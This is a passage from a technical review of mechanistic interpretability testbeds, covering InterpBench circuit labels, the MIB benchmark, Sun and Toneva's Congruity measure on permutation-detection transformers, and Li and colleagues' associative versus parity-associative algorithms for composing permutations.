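EAP's low score could therefore reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained their models. But EAP also does worse than EAP-IG on many tasks in pretrained language models, so the testbed probably isn't the whole explanation. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on the same 16 models and the IOI model and found a smaller gap. It counted how many connections separated each proposed circuit from the true one. EAP averaged 3.61, EAP-IG 2.98, and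 the paper's own method 3.16. That method fits a sparse linear regression to recorded activations, without interventions. Between 72% and 81% of each method's errors were missed connections, so a strategy classifier that relies on these circuits could miss the one step that distinguishes two algorithms.

### How reliable the circuit labels are

Training used only interchange interventions, so other interventions provide an independent check of the labels. Gupta and colleagues tried zero ablation, which sets a component's activations to zero. Of the 16 main models, 8 had at least one component outside the circuit whose ablation changed some answers. The worst case was a model that compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets, where zeroing a typical outside component changed 75% of outputs. In the spam detector, zeroing the circuit's own components had no effect, while zeroing an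 outside one changed up to 10% of outputs.

The researchers acknowledge that the circuits may be "not entirely true", but note that many in the field consider zero ablation unreliable. The constant loophole gives a harmless explanation for at least some of these effects. In the 3x + 2 example, if C always outputs 2, setting its output to zero changes the answer from 5 to 3, although C carries no information about x. Consistent with this, the activations of most outside components with large effects varied little. Replacing the activations of single components outside the circuit with their averages, which preserves constants, had almost no effect.

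Replacing all the outside components with their averages at once was more damaging, and accuracy fell below 90% in 9 of the 16 models. In the frac_prevs model, no outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original, and only 84% stayed within 0.25, even though 0.25 is a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1. A component that never varied would already equal its average, so some of these components must vary between inputs or positions. Testing components one at a time was not enough to rule out that they contribute to the answer. The damage doesn't prove that they do, since replacing so many components at once can put a network into a state that never arose in training.

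Anders and Garriga-Alonso had a similar concern about the original training, which swapped only one component outside the circuit at a time. Two heads outside the circuit could both affect the output, with each compensating when the other was swapped. They changed the strictness loss to select each outside component with 50% probability and swap all the selected ones together. The 69 later InterpBench models use this version.

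The change may have made the later models' labels more reliable than those of the main 16, even though many of the later models score slightly below 100% on the training measures. In ten of the later models, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from other inputs. The circuits still gave the full model's answer 97.3% to 100% of the time. The comparison with the main 16 is indirect, because the two groups have different tasks and went through different interventions.

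Geng and colleagues also found that keeping only the connections listed in the released label files can drop contributions that the planted circuit needs, so they kept every outgoing connection of each listed component. On nine of the ten models, EAP-IG then found circuits of the same size that matched the full model's answers better, on average, than the planted circuit did. On the tenth, both scored 100%. Some connections in the expanded planted circuit are presumably useless, so another circuit of equal size can do better. Matching the model's behaviour is therefore not a reliable way to identify the planted circuit.

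### Small models as a minimum test

Gupta and colleagues concede that their models are very small and each carries out only one algorithm. They defend the benchmark as a "worst-case analysis", arguing that a method that fails here won't give faithful results on a state-of-the-art language model. Lindner and colleagues similarly defended compiled models as a minimum bar.

*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), provides data to test this. The researchers evaluated circuit-discovery methods on pretrained language models and trained their own model on the simplified IOI circuit using strict IIT. On the pretrained models, where the true circuit is unknown, they measured circuit–model distance, which is the difference between the circuit's preference for the correct answer and the full model's, averaged over circuits of many sizes. A distance of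 zero is best. All the results below are for the IOI task.

| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
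| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Exact patching intervenes on every connection instead of estimating the effects from gradients. It did worse than random scores on the planted circuit but had the best result on GPT-2 small, so choosing methods by the planted test alone would have ruled it out. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its poor result came from testing connections one at a time and from using fewer examples because it is slow.

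Methods that did well on the planted circuit didn't reliably do well on language models either. Information flow routes, a method that looks for similarity between one component's output and another's input, tied with a version of EAP-IG on the planted circuit but did far worse on both language models.

This is only one planted model, and the two measures are different. A low distance means a circuit behaves like the full model, while AUROC measures whether the method found the right connections. Exact patching might also have found the wrong connections in GPT-2, but nobody has the ground truth to check.

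Geng and colleagues' results give the defence some support. They tested faithfulness, the usual score for choosing between circuits, on pairs of circuits of equal size produced by the same discovery method. In 8.7% of pairs from the InterpBench models, faithfulness was higher for the circuit that matched the full model's answers less often on new inputs. In pretrained language models this happened in 18.0% of pairs, so a weakness that appeared in the small models was more common in the larger ones. On InterpBench, though, the average loss from a wrong choice was less than half a percentage point for every discovery method. Some of these wrong choices may be noise, since each score is based on 100 prompts.

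The defence therefore seems reasonable when a weakness comes from the method itself, but not when it comes from how the models were trained. Researchers should find out why a method failed on InterpBench before rejecting it.

### Several circuits in one model

Each InterpBench model performs only one task, whereas language models use the same components for many. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to address this difference by training transformers in which several circuits share MLPs but not attention heads. They designed circuits by hand for four tasks: checking whether brackets balance, checking whether there are more opening than closing brackets, removing consecutive duplicates, and removing any token that has appeared before. A token at the start of each input indicates the task.

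Random strings of brackets are almost never balanced, so a model can be about 99% accurate by always answering "unbalanced". Swaps between such strings would rarely change the answer, so they would reveal little about the circuit. The researchers therefore built a training set with fixed shares of balanced strings and of strings that fail in different ways.

They hoped that individual neurons would take part in unrelated tasks, as they do in language models, but did not get to check this. They had also planned to test sparse autoencoders, which try to separate such overlapping activity into interpretable features. They note that a failure would be ambiguous, because the autoencoder might have missed the features or strict IIT might not have produced them.

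### From circuits to strategies

Strict IIT leaves the details inside each component open, so finding the right components isn't enough to identify the algorithm. Gupta and colleagues did not constrain the parts inside a head, so a model can solve its task through where the head attends, what it reads and writes there, or both. The planted circuit therefore doesn't determine the attention patterns, and a classifier that relies on the compiled program's pattern could misclassify a model that passed every training check.

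Interchange interventions on whole components don't show which encoding a model uses either. The two versions of frac_prevs, which mark either the "x" tokens or all the others, carry the same information, so if later components interpret the marks accordingly, every swap gives the same result. The coarser the components, the more algorithms fit the label. If a single layer adds three numbers, it might add them all at once or add two first and then the third. A swap could distinguish these only if the intermediate sum had its own component.

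A second part of MIB works with variables instead of whole components, which is closer to what a strategy classifier needs. One proposed algorithm for two-digit addition carries a one when the units add up to ten or more. On 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. With the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, the algorithm predicts 32 instead. Researchers look for directions in the model's activations that make it answer 32 when the values along them are swapped between the two problems. The best method in this part, distributed alignment search, learns those directions using the proposed algorithm's predictions. This can support an algorithm that someone has already proposed, but the language models in this part of MIB have no planted algorithm to compare the result with.

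Interchange-based classifiers also have an unfair advantage on InterpBench. Gupta and colleagues trained the main models until they passed every interchange test in the validation data, so a classifier that repeats those tests on the same components should recognise the planted algorithm almost by construction. A fairer test would withhold the assignment of variables to components from the classifier, or use a different kind of evidence.

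Like TracrBench, the collection has only one algorithm for most tasks. Strict IIT doesn't require this, since researchers can train the same architecture on the same task with a different target circuit. A testbed based on permutation detection does so, with 600 variants and six built-in algorithms.

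## Permutation detection: telling six built-in algorithms apart

Sun and Toneva built this testbed to check a method for deciding whether two models use the same algorithm without working out what either algorithm is. The task is to tell whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, with each number appearing exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs for the task, compiled them with Tracr, and used strict IIT to train 100 transformers to follow each one. All 600 transformers do the same task, so a classifier can't identify the algorithm just by recognising the task, as it could with TracrBench.

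The transformers have 2 to 6 layers and 32 to 2,048 dimensions, and all of them are at least 96% accurate. That accuracy is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the share of permutations among its test lists. Only about 0.04% of random lists are permutations, so a model that always answered "no" would be right on more than 99.9% of random lists.

### The six algorithms

The table shows how each algorithm would handle two shorter lists, [3, 1, 4, 2], which is a permutation of 1 to 4, and [3, 1, 3, 2], which is not.

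| Algorithm | On 3, 1, 4, 2 | On 3, 1, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sort, subtract neighbours, check that all differences are equal | 1, 1, 1: yes | 1, 1, 0: no |
| 2. Sort in descending order, add each element's position, check that all sums are equal | 4, 4, 4, 4: yes | 3, 4, 4, 4: no |
| 3. Sort, add the same list in reverse, check that all sums are equal | 5, 5, 5, 5: yes | 4, 5, 5, 4: no |
| 4. Sort, check that odd and even numbers alternate | odd, even, odd, even: yes | odd, even, odd, odd: no |
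| 5. Look for two equal elements | none: yes | 3 and 3: no |
| 6. Replace each element with the number of smaller elements, look for repeats | 2, 0, 3, 1: yes | 2, 0, 2, 1: no |

Sun and Toneva call the first four algorithms sorting-based and the last two counting-based. Looking for repeats is enough because ten numbers between 1 and 10 with no repeats must include all ten. The appendix lists two further steps for algorithm 5, adding neighbouring elements and checking that the results are equal, with no explanation of what they contribute.

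As described, the algorithms don't always agree. Algorithm 1 accepts 2, 2, 2, 2 because all the differences are 0, and algorithm 3 accepts 1, 1, 4, 4 because all the sums are 5. The actual programs may handle such cases separately. If they don't, someone could recognise algorithm 3 from its answers alone by giving it a list of five 1s and five 10s, but random test lists would almost never reveal the difference.

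The two families may also share a step. Tracr's sorting program begins by counting the smaller elements, as algorithm 6 does. If the sorting step here works the same way, algorithm 6 does only the first half of a sort.

### How Congruity compares two models

Sun and Toneva's measure, Congruity, is based on the idea that if two models use the same algorithm, each should be about as similar to the other as it is to variants of itself. A variant is a different model that uses the same algorithm. In this experiment, a model's variants are the other transformers trained to follow the same program.

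To measure how far apart two models are, the researchers run both on the same inputs and try to convert the activations of one into those of the other with a linear map:

d(1, 2) = max( min‖A·H₁ − H₂‖, min‖H₁ − B·H₂‖ )

H₁ and H₂ are the two models' activations, each concatenated across all layers. A and B are the best-fitting linear maps in each direction among those that never lengthen a vector. The distance is the larger of the two remaining errors.

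The procedure starts with a total *s* of 0 and repeats these steps *n* times:

1. Draw two variants of the first model, h₁ and h₁*, and two of the second, h₂ and h₂*.
2. Add 1 to *s* if h₁ is at least as close to h₁* as it is to h₂.
3. Add 1 to *s* if h₂ is at least as close to h₂* as it is to h₁.

The result is 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|. Each round adds 0, 1 or 2 to the total, so *s*/*n* lies between 0 and 2.

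Suppose *n* is 100. If the two models use very different algorithms, each is always closer to its own variant, so *s* is 200 and the score is 1 − |2 − 1| = 0. If they use the same algorithm and their variants are equally diverse, each is closer to its own variant about half the time, so *s* is about 100 and the score is about 1 − |1 − 1| = 1.

However, the formula can also give 1 for two algorithms that are easy to tell apart. Suppose the first model's variants are 1 unit from each other, the second model's are 9 units from each other, and the two groups are 5 units apart. Step 2 then always adds 1 and step 3 never does, so *s* is again 100. Reporting the two comparisons separately would reveal such cases, but the paper reports only the combined score.

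### The results as a matrix

The researchers compared every algorithm with every other. These are the average scores by family:

| | Sorting (1–4) | Counting (5–6) |
|---|---|---|
| **Sorting (1–4)** | 0.43 overall, high for the same algorithm | 0.01 |
| **Counting (5–6)** | 0.01 | High for the same algorithm, no average given |

This resembles a confusion matrix, but Congruity doesn't assign labels. Sun and Toneva did not turn it into a classifier, but someone could do so by comparing a new model with reference models for each algorithm and choosing the algorithm with the highest score. If every score were low, the answer would be "none of these". This would work even for strategies nobody has described, because the reference models only need to be grouped, not explained.

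The high scores on the diagonal are weaker evidence than they look. When two models share an algorithm, all the variants come from the same pool of 100, so by symmetry the expected score is about 1 whatever the distance measures. A pool of unrelated models would also get about 1 when compared with itself.

The low scores elsewhere are informative, but any systematic difference between two pools can produce them. Strict IIT needs a transformer with at least as many layers as the compiled model, so algorithms with more steps may have ended up in deeper transformers. Comparing the smaller and larger halves of the 100 models for one algorithm would test this. A score well below 1 would mean that Congruity partly reflects model size.

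### What a score of 0.43 means

If models are usually closer to their own variants, a score of 0.43 means this is true in about 79% of comparisons, and a score of 0.01 means it is true in 99.5%. So two sorting algorithms are distinguishable but similar, while sorting and counting are rarely confused.

The average similarity between different sorting algorithms may be lower than 0.43. The paper describes that figure as the average of the whole four-by-four block, which would include the four comparisons of an algorithm with itself. If those four scores are near 1, the other twelve average about 0.24.

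Sun and Toneva suggest that Congruity could serve as a graded measure of how much two algorithms differ. *When are two algorithms the same?*, a 2025 paper, similarly replaces the yes-or-no question for ordinary programs with a distance based on chains of changes that preserve what a program computes. Congruity scores are harder to compare across experiments, though. In another test, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 naming parts of speech with GPT-2 predicting the next token of ordinary text and got 0.48. It would be odd to conclude from this that the two tasks have more in common than two programs that both begin by sorting the same list.

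That test has no ground truth, but some of its results fit the researchers' expectations. The score was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which they expected to depend mostly on grammar. The score for articles and prepositions was no different from the overall average.

Whether the four sorting algorithms count as one strategy or four is partly a matter of choice. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise rule captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. For 21 and 6, one version divides once and keeps the remainder, 3. Another subtracts 6 repeatedly, getting 15, 9 and then 3. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are two algorithms, and the difference disappears on a machine that divides by repeated subtraction.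 Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, calls such judgements "really a subjective decision".

Sun and Toneva prove that the level of detail has to be fixed in advance. At the coarsest level, any two models that give the same answers share the one-step algorithm "turn the input into the output". In Congruity, the choice of variants sets the level. If the variants of a sorting model included every model that sorts, algorithms 1 to 4 would count as a single strategy.

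A sensible rule is to separate two algorithms when they respond differently to something the classifier's user might do. Algorithms 1 and 4 give the same answer on almost every list, but interventions can distinguish them. For example, replacing the first two entries of the sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4 with those of 3, 4, 4, 4 gives 3, 4, 3, 4. Algorithm 4 still answers "yes" because odd and even numbers alternate, but Algorithm 1 answers "no" because the differences between consecutive entries are 1, −1 and 1. Someone who wants to edit a model's intermediate steps needs to know which of the two it uses, while someone who wants to predict its running time may only need to know that it sorts. A test could therefore report accuracy both for the six algorithms and for the two families.

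### GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva also applied Congruity to natural models. They used GPT-2 small and medium and several sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models. The task was indirect object identification, the name-completion task from InterpBench. They made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the known circuit with the same heads' outputs on a sentence where the two names were swapped. They then compared activations on 200 sentences.

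The average score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13. Within the two families, the averages were 0.73 and 0.92, but the paper doesn't say which figure belongs to which family. Two pairs from different families were unusually similar, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. The researchers couldn't explain this, but suggested that the heads that copy the correct name might work similarly in these models.

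The labels for these models come from earlier interpretability work, because nobody planted the algorithms in them. That work could be wrong or could divide the models differently. For GPT-2, the source is *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which found that the circuit known from GPT-2 small also exists in GPT-2 medium. For Pythia, it is *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), which found much the same algorithm in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

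Both papers describe broadly the same steps as InterpBench's simplified circuit. An important difference is in the heads that lower a name's score. In GPT-2 small these heads lower the correct name's score, but Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia they help by lowering the wrong name's score.

GPT-2 medium doesn't fit this division well. Merullo and colleagues found that its main head of this type also lowers the repeated name and contributes more than any other head to the model's preference for the correct answer. In this respect, GPT-2 medium is closer to Pythia than to GPT-2 small. That might explain its similarity to Pythia-160M, but not the similarity between Pythia-410M and GPT-2 small.

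Circuits also differ within Pythia. The larger models' circuits use heads that specialise in detecting duplicate tokens, but Pythia-160M's doesn't. Tigges and colleagues also saw some heads lose their roles during training and others take over, but they still count this as one algorithm because the main steps remained. A stricter definition of an algorithm would change the labels and the verdict on Congruity.

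Each family has its own architecture and training data, so even if the labels are right, congruity could separate GPT-2 from Pythia without detecting anything about how they identify the indirect object. The planted models are better evidence on this point because Sun and Toneva could vary the architecture while keeping the algorithm fixed.

### Several algorithms can fit one network

A more basic objection is that a network may not have a single correct algorithm to find. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine it uniquely, and Méloux and colleagues argue that explanations of neural networks are often not identifiable. They found 85 circuits that perfectly matched their small XOR network, and each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

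Their intervention tests of two candidate algorithms gave 159 perfect matches between an algorithm's steps and parts of the network, including some for each algorithm. For example, XOR can be written as "at least one input is true, but not both" or as "the first is true and the second is not, or the reverse". These formulas have different intermediate steps, but a network could pass the tests for both.

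The problem got worse in larger networks. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit-based explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which gives some hope that models with many tasks have fewer competing explanations. But choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

The number of possible explanations also depends on how freely researchers can match parts of an algorithm to parts of a network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted matching can fit any algorithm to any network. They also matched the algorithm for indirect object identification to language models with random weights, and the models' outputs under interchange interventions agreed with the algorithm's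 100% of the time. These models can't do the task, so the matching must have supplied the algorithm. Restricting the matching to linear maps avoids this result, but Sutter and colleagues point out that networks may store some information non-linearly.

Planting an algorithm doesn't remove this difficulty. The label records what the makers trained the model to do, but the model may also pass the tests for another algorithm. A classifier that names that other algorithm would be marked wrong, even though the usual criteria can't show that it is. Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic option of accepting several explanations, as long as each helps to predict or control the network. For a strategy classifier, that would mean judging its answers by whether they predict the effects of new interventions, with the planted label as only one piece of evidence.

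### How far the theorems answer the objection

Sun and Toneva respond by comparing sets of networks. An algorithm's implementations are all the networks that it correctly describes, and two algorithms are equivalent if they have the same implementations. Sun and Toneva measure how far each implementation of either algorithm is from the nearest implementation of the other, and define the distance *D* between the algorithms as the largest of these values. A network like the one for XOR can implement both algorithms, but the algorithms are still different if other networks implement only one of them.

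The paper then relates *D*, which nobody can measure directly, to the distance *d* between two models' representations:

D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d + 2ω + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

D ≥ (d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1)

Here κ₁ and κ₂ are the diameters of the two sets, the largest distance between two implementations of the same algorithm. Δ bounds how much the two models' outputs differ, and δ₁ and δ₂ bound how far each model's layers are from a linear relationship with its output. ω comes from the information about the circuit that the representations leave out. *L* is larger if small changes to a circuit can cause large changes in its representations.

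Because of the lower bound, a large difference in representations is evidence of different algorithms. If *d* is 10, the three error terms add up to 2, and *L* is 3, *D* is at least 8/4 = 2. The upper bound is less useful when an algorithm has diverse implementations. If both diameters are 4, the bound only guarantees that *D* is at most 8, even with identical representations and no errors.

Sun and Toneva deliberately made the 600 transformers in their testbed diverse, and they acknowledge that many parts of the larger ones may have nothing to do with the planted algorithm. The diameters are therefore probably large, so the theorem gives little assurance that transformers with similar representations use the same algorithm, and the evidence for that has to come from the experiment.

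Estimating a diameter can also require many variants. If the implementations fall into 100 clusters and the rarest contains 1% of them, then by the paper's formula about 760 random variants would be enough to sample every cluster with 95% probability. The language-model experiment used ten variants per model.

The theorems also don't determine which algorithm is the right description of a single network that implements two different ones. Sun and Toneva accept that knowing two models are equivalent isn't enough to identify their algorithm. They instead ask whether models are equivalent, which can be answered even when their algorithm can't be identified.

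### An attention-based classifier on the same models

Congruity uses activations from every layer, but the same 600 models could test a classifier that uses only attention patterns. The experimenter would run every model on the same lists, half of them permutations and half with one repeated number. The models have different numbers of heads, so the classifier couldn't compare heads one by one, but it could record how strongly any head follows a rule such as attending to equal numbers, to smaller numbers or to the neighbouring position.

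These rules would give some of the algorithms a signature. In a sorting model, some head should move each number to its sorted position, so for 3, 1, 4, 2 the first position would read from the 1's position. Algorithm 5 should have a head that attends to equal numbers, and Algorithm 6 should have one that attends to smaller numbers. A sorting model may also have a head that attends to smaller numbers, so to identify Algorithm 6 the classifier would also need to check that no later head moves the numbers.

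Telling the sorting algorithms apart would probably be harder. Algorithms 1 and 4 can both compare each sorted number with its neighbour, and may differ only in whether an MLP subtracts the numbers or checks their parity, so their attention patterns could be identical. Since strict IIT doesn't fix the attention patterns, models of the same algorithm might not share a signature.

A classifier trained on these models could also learn to recognise some quirk of the compiled program instead of the algorithm, because all 100 models of an algorithm descend from one program. A fairer test would use two independently written programs for each algorithm, one for training and the other for testing. It would also leave one algorithm out of training, to see whether the classifier can output "none of these" for it.

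Sun and Toneva did not test an attention-based classifier. Their code is public, but it is unclear whether anyone else has tried such a classifier on these models. Li and colleagues used attention patterns, along with other signatures, to study the two algorithms their models learned for tracking shuffles.

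## Permutation composition: signatures of two learned algorithms

Li and colleagues listed four algorithms that a transformer could use to track shuffles, worked out what measurements each should produce, and compared these predictions with models they had trained without building in an algorithm. The models fell into two groups. Extra training beforehand could push a model into either group, which is a weak form of planting an algorithm.

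### The task and the meaning of parity

Suppose three objects start in the order ABC. Swapping the first two gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives ACB and then CAB, so the order of the swaps matters.

Each such rearrangement is a permutation. Three objects have six permutations: one leaves everything in place, three swap two objects, and two rotate all three. This set is called S3. Li and colleagues also used S5, the set of all 120 permutations of five objects. The model reads one permutation at a time and after each must give the current state, the order produced by all the permutations so far.

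A permutation is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps to produce, and even otherwise. A rotation of three objects takes two swaps, so it is even. To find the parity of the current state, a model only has to count the odd permutations so far and check whether that count is odd or even. This is much easier than finding the state itself, because the count doesn't depend on the order of the actions. Knowing the parity also halves the number of possible states. After an even number of swaps, three objects that started as ABC can only be in the order ABC, BCA or CAB.

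### Four candidate algorithms

Take four actions: swap the first two objects, swap the last two, swap the first two, swap the last two.

The sequential algorithm applies the permutations in turn, one per layer. The order goes from ABC to BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB.

The associative algorithm combines neighbouring actions without first computing the state they apply to. The first two actions together move the front object to the back, and so do the last two. Doing this twice turns ABC into CAB. Each layer doubles the number of actions combined, so four actions need two layers and 16 need four.

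The parallel algorithm combines all the actions in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. This is possible for three objects because every action is a rotation, a swap, or one followed by the other. A model can add up the rotations, reversing the direction of any that come after an odd number of swaps, but this method doesn't work for five objects.

The parity-associative algorithm finds the parity in a few early layers by counting, and works out the rest of the state by combining neighbours. In the example, four swaps make the parity even, which leaves ABC, BCA and CAB as possible states, and the associative part picks out CAB. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for solving the task this way. They left open how the model represents the rest of the state, so the label covers a family of algorithms.

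Theoretical work suggests that the sequential and associative algorithms are both plausible. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) constructed recurrent networks that combine *k* actions in *k* steps, and multilayer networks that do so in about log *k* layers by combining neighbouring pairs. They also proved that the kind of two-layer network they studied needs a width that grows exponentially with *k*.

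### The predicted signatures

Li and colleagues derived two main signatures for each algorithm. The first comes from linear probes, which try to read the state at each position from the activations there. With sequences of length *T*, an ideal probe at layer *l* should be right on *l*/*T* of the states under the sequential algorithm and 2^*l*/*T* under the associative one. For 16 actions, this gives:

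| Layer | Sequential | Associative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 2/16 |
| 2 | 2/16 | 4/16 |
| 3 | 3/16 | 8/16 |
| 4 | 4/16 | 16/16 |

The sequential column leaves out the first state, which is the first action and needs no combining. A real probe would also get some states right by guessing. With three objects, a guess among six states is right 1/6 of the time, so the expected accuracy at layer 3 is about 32% for the sequential algorithm and 58% for the associative one. For the parity-associative algorithm it is about 67%, because parity narrows the six possible states to three.

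The second signature comes from activation patching. The experimenter changes only the first action, which changes the final state, then restores the original activations at the first few positions of one layer and checks whether the original answer returns. The number of positions that need restoring shows how far the information about the first action has moved. Under the associative algorithm, that information is at the eighth position after layer 3, in the product of the first eight actions, so restoring only the first seven positions should not bring back the original answer.

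| Algorithm | Positions to restore | State probe | Parity probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One more with each layer | Improves steadily | Improves steadily or stays flat |
| Parallel | Only the first, up to a fixed layer, then all | Perfect after a fixed layer | Perfect after a fixed layer |
| Associative | Twice as many with each layer | Doubles with each layer | Doubles with each layer or stays flat |
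| Parity-associative | As for associative if the parity is unchanged, otherwise all from an early layer | Doubles with each layer | Perfect from an early layer |

The parity probe's accuracy can stay flat because a model may encode the state without storing its parity in a form that a linear probe can decode.

### Two groups of trained models

The researchers generated one million sequences of 100 permutations for each task and trained on 90% of them. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, a small 12-layer language model pretrained on text. They also tried other sizes of Pythia and several GPT-2 models.

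With both three and five objects, some models matched the associative signature and others the parity-associative one, even among models that differed only in the order of their training data. No model matched the sequential or parallel signature. It is not very surprising that none were sequential, since a 12-layer model that takes one step per layer could track only about the first dozen states. Combining neighbouring permutations would cover all 100 states in seven layers.

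The two signatures always placed each model in the same group. In parity-associative models, a probe could read the parity from early layers, well before it could read the state. In associative models, it could read the parity only at the last layer or not at all.

Separating the patching results by parity gave more specific evidence. Both groups of models showed the doubling pattern when the changed first action had the same parity as the original, but only the associative models showed it when the parity was different. Once the parity-associative models had computed the parity, in roughly layers 3 to 5, restoring the early positions produced answers with the wrong parity. This restored the rest of the state information, but the final position already held the parity of the changed sequence. This is good evidence that these models use the parity they compute.

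The groups also differed on longer sequences. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy fell below 98%, separately for the state and for its parity. The two cutoffs were the same in associative models, but in parity-associative models parity stayed accurate at longer lengths than the state did. Associative models generally had the higher state cutoff, so knowing a model's strategy would help predict the length at which its accuracy drops.

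Training curves showed the same difference. Associative models improved on state and parity together, while parity-associative models learned parity for all 100 positions before they started to get the states right.

### Parity heads

The attention patterns are the most relevant evidence for a classifier that uses attention alone. In the early layers of parity-associative models, Li and colleagues found heads that attend almost only to odd permutations, which they called parity heads. They scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. These are the highest-scoring heads in each type of model:

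| Model | Highest score | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three objects, parity-associative | 90.1% | 86.4% | 67.1% |
| Three objects, associative | 3.3% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Five objects, parity-associative | 83.6% | 80.6% | 50.3% |
| Five objects, associative | 5.9% | 3.8% | 3.2% |

A rule such as "at least two early heads score above 50%" would easily separate these models. But the scores are averages over 100 examples, so their spread doesn't show how much the scores vary between models.

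A low score also doesn't prove that a model ignores parity. A head that attends only to *even* permutations would score close to zero, but a later layer could work out the parity from the head's output and the sequence length. A head would also score close to zero if it attended equally to every position and read a marker for odd permutations, much as Tracr's frac_prevs program does for x's.

For associative models, the expected pattern is a tree in which each layer attends to positions further back. Li and colleagues kept only attention weights above 0.95 that were also among the strongest to and from each position, and traced them backwards from the final answer. The result looked roughly like a tree with redundant and crossing branches, possibly because several trees overlap. This is weaker evidence than the parity heads, because any set of connections traced back from one position tends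 to fan out. Only the widening gaps between positions are evidence for the associative algorithm in particular.

### Steering a model towards one algorithm

Which algorithm a model learned depended mostly on its architecture and starting weights, and very little on its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on text, and the parity-associative algorithm if they started from random weights. Some models learned neither.

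Li and colleagues then tried to control which algorithm the models learned by adding an extra stage of training. In one version, models with random starting weights first learned to predict the next token in artificial documents. The only tokens were the six permutations of three objects, and each document mixed four topics that favoured different permutations. When these models were then trained on the composition task, they always learned the associative algorithm. A second set of topics gave the same result. Documents of uniformly random permutations didn't change the proportion of models that learned each algorithm, so the effect came from the documents' statistical structure and not just from seeing the tokens earlier. The experiments don't show why that structure favours the associative algorithm.

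In another version, models first learned to predict only the parity of the state. This made them parity-associative whether they started from random weights or from pretrained Pythia weights, which otherwise tend to produce associative models. Adding a penalty that forced an early layer to encode parity had the same effect.

Training on progressively longer sequences did not reliably stop models from using parity. The researchers expected parity to be less useful on short sequences, so they trained five GPT-2 models on sequences of 10 permutations, then 25, 50 and 100. Two models became associative and three parity-associative. All five handled 25 permutations perfectly, and the difference appeared only when training moved to 50, a length to which only the associative models already generalised. A classifier that used only the outputs on short sequences would have missed this difference.

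### Whether the labels are independent of the classifier

A curriculum doesn't guarantee a particular algorithm, so Li and colleagues had to check which one each steered model had learned. They used the two cutoff lengths after 10,000 training steps, without waiting for the full probing and patching signatures to appear. This check shows only that training on parity first produced models whose parity predictions stay accurate at longer lengths than their state predictions. Calling these models "parity-associative" relies on the agreement between measurements in the earlier models.

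Using these labels to test a classifier that also uses cutoff lengths would be circular. They are more useful for testing one that uses attention patterns, because the cutoffs come only from the model's outputs. But if that classifier agreed with the labels, this would show only that parity heads and longer parity cutoffs occur together. It would not show that either identifies the algorithm, since two models could have identical cutoffs and still find the states in different ways.

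The curriculum could serve as the label, since the experimenter knows it without measurement. But training on parity first could create parity heads that survive later training even if the model stops using them, and a classifier would then detect the model's training history rather than its algorithm. Disabling the heads would help show whether the model still uses them, because a model that relies on them should start outputting states with the wrong parity. The best test set is probably a group of models trained without a curriculum that differ only in the order of their data. The labels would come from patching, and the classifier would be given only attention.

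Li and colleagues warn that their signatures are necessary but not sufficient. Models labeled parity-associative, for example, don't seem to store the non-parity part of the state in the same way. With three objects, the final activations formed a triangular prism, with parity along one axis and three clusters around it, but which states shared a cluster varied from model to model. In a five-object model, the clusters mostly reflected the position of a single object.

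Calling a signature "necessary" assumes that the measurement would detect it in any form. In a similar task, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, found that a linear probe was only 51.1% accurate on a binary property that the model had learned. The model represented this property as the product of two others, each of which a linear probe could read. A model may therefore have computed parity in an early layer even if a probe can't find it there.

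### Parity as one of several shortcuts

Zhang and Li also studied what happens when sequences are too long for a model to get exact states right. They trained small transformers on many groups of actions, including the 12 even permutations of four objects. Parity can't distinguish these permutations because they are all even. But they fall into three classes of four, and the class of the final state doesn't depend on the order of the actions. From position 17 to position 100, one model identified the right class 99.96% of the time and the exact state 24.98% of the time, about what guessing among the four states in a class would give.

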